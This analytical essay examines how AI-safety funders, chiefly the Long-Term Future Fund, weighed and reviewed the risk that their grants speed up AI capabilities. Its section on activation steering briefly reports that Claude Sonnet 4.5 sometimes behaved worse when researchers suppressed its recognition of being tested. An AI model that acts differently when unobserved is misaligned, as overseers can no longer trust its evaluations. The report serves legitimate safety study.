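The Long-Term Future Fund's managers settled disagreements by averaging their scores, which ran from −5 to +5. The fund said its threshold for funding in August 2023 was an average of 2.9, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years.

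An average score can hide a serious objection. If four managers give a project 5 and the fifth gives it −5, the average is 3.0 and the project meets the funding threshold. The fifth manager can't score it below −5, whether they think it useless and slightly harmful or fear a disaster. In practice, the managers would presumably discuss such a low score.

The managers also leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited about it and the others were more neutral, a tendency the numbers don't reflect. Zhang explained that one person's excitement is a better sign of a great success than mild approval from everyone. This tendency led to the grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which two managers had doubted.

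This makes sense for a project whose worst likely result is failure. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *long term future fund ask us anything* (2020), a manager said the fund was willing to support projects that would probably not work out, but wouldn't renew a grant that was clearly failing. If an enthusiastic manager is wrong about such a project, the fund loses one stipend and stops funding it.

The habit works less well for a project that could advance capabilities, because a funder can't take back a published method by refusing to renew the grant. EA Funds also warned donors that it had much less control over its grantees than the head of an organization has over staff, so it might be less able to stop them from sharing dangerous information. It didn't expect to solve this problem. Therefore, nearly all of the fund's influence over the risk came before it paid out a grant.

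The manager most excited about a project is also the one most likely to have overestimated it. If five managers make independent errors of similar size, the highest estimate is on average about 1.2 standard deviations too high. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse within a single fund. It matters less when the worst outcome is a wasted stipend, because an occasional great success can make up for many wasted stipends.

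The other managers' reasons for being neutral also matter. One may have given a steering project a middling score because it seems unlikely to achieve anything, while another may have done so because it could greatly help both safety and AI companies, and these effects seem roughly to cancel out. The fund usually treats these scores alike, but only the second manager has noticed a risk. Asking managers to score benefit and harm separately would reveal the difference with little extra work.

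ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a similar scale, with a bar of about 2.5 to 3, but the fund then sends approved grants to other reviewers for further checks. The fund is also wary of "safety-washing", work that makes dangerous AI look safe and so encourages complacency.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund considers each adviser's judgment separately instead of using a single average score. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each adviser specified how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and the person providing the money specified how far to defer to each adviser. A computer used this information to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and the funder could then adjust the final amounts. This lets the funder stop a grant that a few enthusiastic advisers have pushed through, but only if the funder sees the problem.

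### What rejected applicants do next

Refusing a grant can also advance capabilities. In 2023 Chan argued that more researchers were probably going to Anthropic, which studies AI safety while building some of the most capable models, because the LTFF was short of money. He knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety and had few other options. He strongly suspected that many of the applicants he wanted to fund but couldn't would be much less likely to join such a company if they got a grant.

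Chan's evidence came from conversations with people in the field. It deserves some weight, since few others had evaluated as many of these applications. But people hoping for a grant have a reason to tell a fund manager that they will work on capabilities if they aren't funded. If managers gave such claims much weight, they would also reward applicants for making them.

A colleague at the fund agreed that Chan was right while money was so short, but expected that to change if the fund lowered its bar for grants. The fund would then also pay promising people to study, and the colleague considered such skill-building grants riskier.

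When a safety fund's bar is high, the applicants who just miss it are often good enough to work at a leading AI company, so a refusal may send them there. More money can lower the bar until the applicants who just clear it may not yet be good enough for such a job, and a grant for study could help them get one. The fund's marginal grants can therefore change from keeping people away from capabilities work to preparing them for it. By spring 2024 the LTFF's bar had fallen to the level that Chan's colleague had in mind.

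A grant for study may still be worth making, because most newcomers won't join a capabilities team and some will do important safety research. Linch Zhang's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024) lists helping talented people move into work on existential risk among the fund's main purposes. But the manager has to compare what an applicant would probably do if funded with what they would do otherwise, and the result can differ between two people who propose the same project.

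Chan also considered the LTFF almost the only funder of independent alignment research in 2023. Several other funders now make similar grants, so a good researcher refused by one of them is less likely to be left with an AI company as the only option. A manager who turns down a risky project in 2026 can therefore worry somewhat less that the applicant will join an AI company, but has somewhat more reason to worry that another funder will pay for the project without noticing the risk.

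## Checking whether past grants did harm

A list of the LTFF's worst grants would have done much to reassure the donor who feared in 2023 that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. Zhang said he couldn't name the ten worst or estimate the damage they had done because the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well, but that it was working on this.

Zhang's doubt that any such project has much more than a 60 or 70 percent chance of doing good therefore came mostly from theory. He gave the example of research into a bug in one type of language model, which helps only if a company goes on to build larger models of that type and understanding the bug advances safety more than capabilities. He warned readers not to rely on his exact figures. He thought that even ten more years of reflection, without new evidence, could not raise the probability much above 90 percent.

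Zhang guessed that the LTFF was better at avoiding capabilities risk than most, and perhaps all, other large funders of this kind. But he thought a donor with good judgement who cared only about this risk and could find good projects directly would do better still.

Oliver Habryka found a different version of the donor's worry plausible. He doubted that AI safety was a front for capabilities work, but thought AI companies and people in the effective altruism network might have captured the field and be using it mainly to build their own influence. He thought the billions that people make from AI had skewed their beliefs about its risks. He called this one of several ways to see the situation and said he tried to counteract it in his own evaluations, although by then he did only a small minority of the evaluations. If he was right, a fund could not learn much about its past grants by asking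 well-connected people in the field whether those grants had helped.

Caleb Parikh, criticizing a rival scheme called the Nonlinear Fund, argued that existing funders already supported so many projects that many of the rest were "net negative by their lights" or had little upside. That can't have been true of the LTFF in the autumn of 2023, when, according to EA Funds' fundraising appeal, Lawrence Chan wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had just evaluated, far more than the fund could afford. But if Parikh's description fits periods when money is plentiful, the grants made then deserve the closest check, because the weakest of them resemble projects that funders consider harmful.

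Zhang and colleagues later summed up the exchange by saying they could not give strong assurances. Zhang guessed that the managers who replied to the donor were more negative or uncertain than the fund's median manager.

### What a good record would prove

In the earlier example of 100 coin-toss grants, each grant has a 60 percent chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm. The total averages +20, and luck typically moves it by about 10 in either direction, so it rarely falls to zero or below.

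Now suppose all the grants depend on one assumption, such as that companies will use better control of their models mainly for safety. The assumption has a 75 percent chance of being right. If it is, each grant has a 70 percent chance of doing good, and if not, only 30 percent. Any single grant still has a 60 percent chance of doing good overall. But the fund will almost certainly do net harm if the assumption is wrong, and making 1,000 grants instead of 100 would not help.

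Rare disasters cause a different problem. Suppose the grants are independent, as in the original example, but each also has a 1-in-200 chance of doing an extra 100 units of harm.

| 100 grants | Average total | Chance of net good |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | +20 | 97% |
| Dependent on one assumption | +20 | 75% |
| Independent, with rare disasters | −30 | 59% |

A fund whose grants occasionally cause disasters can easily misjudge its own impact. It has about a 61 percent chance of making 100 grants without a disaster, and its record would then look as good as that of a fund with no such risk, even though its grants do harm on average.

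A review is much better at revealing a mistaken assumption. If the fund in the example checked ten grants and found that seven had done harm, the chance that its assumption was wrong would rise from 25 percent to about 91 percent. The fund could then change its approach long before making 100 grants.

Zhang thought that a funder makes a fair number of grants, that one or a few of them might well dominate the total effect, and that their results are highly but not perfectly correlated. He also pointed out that a funder may not make enough grants that matter before powerful AI arrives. A review of past grants can help only if someone can tell whether a grant did harm, which is hard even for research that became well known.

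### Activation steering since 2023

The LTFF's last full payout report gives outcomes for some grants. Joshua Clymer, for instance, published his benchmark and found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks did not naturally do so on hard ones. For the $40,000 activation steering grant, the report gives the managers' reasons but no outcome.

Anthropic made steering famous in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a temporary public version of its model. Researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they strengthened it until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers.

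Later uses were more practical. In August 2025 Anthropic researchers described "persona vectors", which correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Steering a finished model away from a bad trait also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge, but applying the vectors during training preserved more of its ability. The following month, Anthropic reported using steering in safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising that it was being tested, it sometimes behaved worse.

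These examples show that a leading company took up steering, as the managers had expected, but not that steering made its products more valuable. The lower test scores are modest evidence against the managers' worry, since few customers want a model that behaves better but answers fewer questions correctly. But AI companies rarely disclose how they adjust the models they sell, so outsiders could easily miss a profitable use of steering.

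Even a profitable use of steering would be weak evidence that the $40,000 grant did harm, because the main results were public before the grant and other groups published similar methods in 2023. To blame the grant, someone would have to find a product team that learned about steering from the resulting paper and would otherwise have learned about it much later. Alexander Turner's larger grants are a better place to look for harm, because they supported the development of the method.

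### Sparse autoencoders and the people who built them

The LTFF also paid independent researchers to work on sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues described this work as quite similar to research Anthropic later published and a precursor to Golden Gate Claude. Zhang, who is not an expert in the field, counted the research by both groups among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023.

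A senior figure in technical AI safety disputed this after seeing a private draft. This person argued that the two groups had published at around the same time, but only Anthropic's results were strong enough to persuade other researchers to extend the work. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming. If the argument is right, companies would have had the method anyway, so the grants probably did little harm through the method itself, but the grants also did less good than Zhang thought.

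Some of the work did reach companies. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), which looks back at grants made through its platform, describes grants of $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom in July 2023. Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game and became a set of free interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. The LTFF later funded it too. Bloom released a software library for sparse autoencoders, worked with DeepMind on a related project, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

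DeepMind and Anthropic presumably benefit from the tools, since they use them. But understanding a model better might help a company notice deception, fix a fault that annoys customers, or both, and we can't tell which just from knowing that a company uses the tools.

Zhang believed Anthropic had hired some of the LTFF-funded researchers to continue their interpretability work. He thought safety work at large AI companies was good or even great, though he did not find the case very robust, and he was fairly strongly against taking non-safety jobs there. By his standards, these hires were probably a benefit. A critic who considers Anthropic dangerous could reply that the hires made the company more attractive to other talented people. To settle this, an evaluator would need to know what the researchers did after they joined and whom Anthropic would have hired instead.

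Career records can at least show how many people went into safety work and how many into capabilities. The LTFF gave $316,000 to an early round of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. A member of the MATS team later reported that its alumni held about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. This person guessed that one new safety researcher does enough good to offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they did not think ten was unreasonable. By either estimate, the programme has done far more good than harm. It would be net negative only if the harm done by one capabilities researcher outweighed the good done by eight safety researchers.

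The MATS guess was about the median researcher, however, and a single graduate who founded a leading AI company might matter more than all the others. Another participant in the same discussion argued that efforts to bring people into the field had probably been strongly net negative if they counted as a cause of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious, and replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must also count benefits broadly, including a community with a long public record of taking the dangers of AI seriously.

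### When caution was the mistake

A fund can also do harm by refusing good projects, and it rarely finds out, because an applicant without money may abandon the work. Linch Zhang learned that his worries about one applicant were probably unfounded only because another grantmaker had funded the applicant before Zhang finished investigating.

Nothing in Zhang's description indicates that those worries were about capabilities, so the case is weak evidence of how often managers overestimate that risk. But a fund could estimate this by recording what it feared when it rejected each application, then checking a few years later what the projects that other funders supported had done. The sample would be biased, since other funders presumably chose the more promising projects, but it would still give a rough rate of false alarms.

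This kind of check would work best for fears about a person's conduct, because other people would probably notice if the person behaved badly. A method may help AI companies without anyone outside them noticing, so a manager who found no sign of harm three years later would have only weak evidence that the fear was unfounded.

### Retrospective reviews

In 2023 EA Funds announced that it was working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants by the LTFF and its sister fund for community projects. The investigators were to compare the grants with Open Philanthropy's, find out which broad categories had done the most good, and look for other lessons. The stated aims did not include counting harmful grants. A representative of the fund later said it had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results, and that finding a better approach should be a priority for the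 next six months.

The LTFF appears never to have published a count of its harmful grants, and its closing announcement in August 2026 doesn't include one. In the announcement, Parikh called the fund's track record "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", which was one of his reasons for not passing the name to a new team, according to EA Funds. A count would have helped donors decide how far to trust those people, some of whom now advise or make grants elsewhere.

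Outsiders have reviewed past grants too, but they mostly look for waste. *Review of past grants*, written nearly two years after the LTFF gave $100,000 to a video game company, found no trace of the promised game, which was meant to explain why it is hard to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Habryka, who had evaluated the application, agreed that the grant was bad in retrospect, but a game that was never released could not have sped up AI. A review that looks only for missing results would count a project that dangerously advanced AI capabilities as a success if the researcher delivered everything promised and thousands of people used it.

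The LTFF's routine monitoring had a similar weakness. Grantees sent progress reports every six months, which could show whether they had done the work. But grantees were in a poor position to report that a company had quietly adopted their method, especially if it did so after their last report.

Other funders' reviews also tend to leave harm out. Manifund argues that it can prove its programme's value by looking at a few great successes, because they make up for the rest. It estimates that $143,000 given to the research group Timaeus in 2023 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on such grants in total. The estimate treats the grant like an early investment in a company and relies on how much money the group later raised. A grant measured this way can never score below zero, and a project that helped AI companies far more than it helped safety could score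 highly if it later attracted funding.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* draws on surveys by Coefficient Giving and conversations with people working on AI risk. It finds that past efforts to recruit and train people had large, predictable effects on those who work on AI safety now. This is useful evidence that the efforts worked, but it can't show how many other people the same efforts led into capabilities work.

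Some funders do discuss the problem in private. One funder who had invested in Anthropic's first large funding round said that uncertainty about whether a grant does good or harm came up repeatedly in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's debates. The funder was certain that Anthropic would have raised as much money without their investment.

A proper review would not be very expensive. One commenter on the video game grant suggested spending 2 percent of a fund's grant money on outside evaluation, and thought a competent person could review three years of grants in four to six months. Two percent of all the money the LTFF ever granted would have been about $700,000.

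Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to publish impact assessments in its quarterly reports. But EA Funds tells donors to expect that most grants will yield "no or modest returns" and that an occasional great success will make up for the rest. An assessment based on that description would have no category for grants that did harm.
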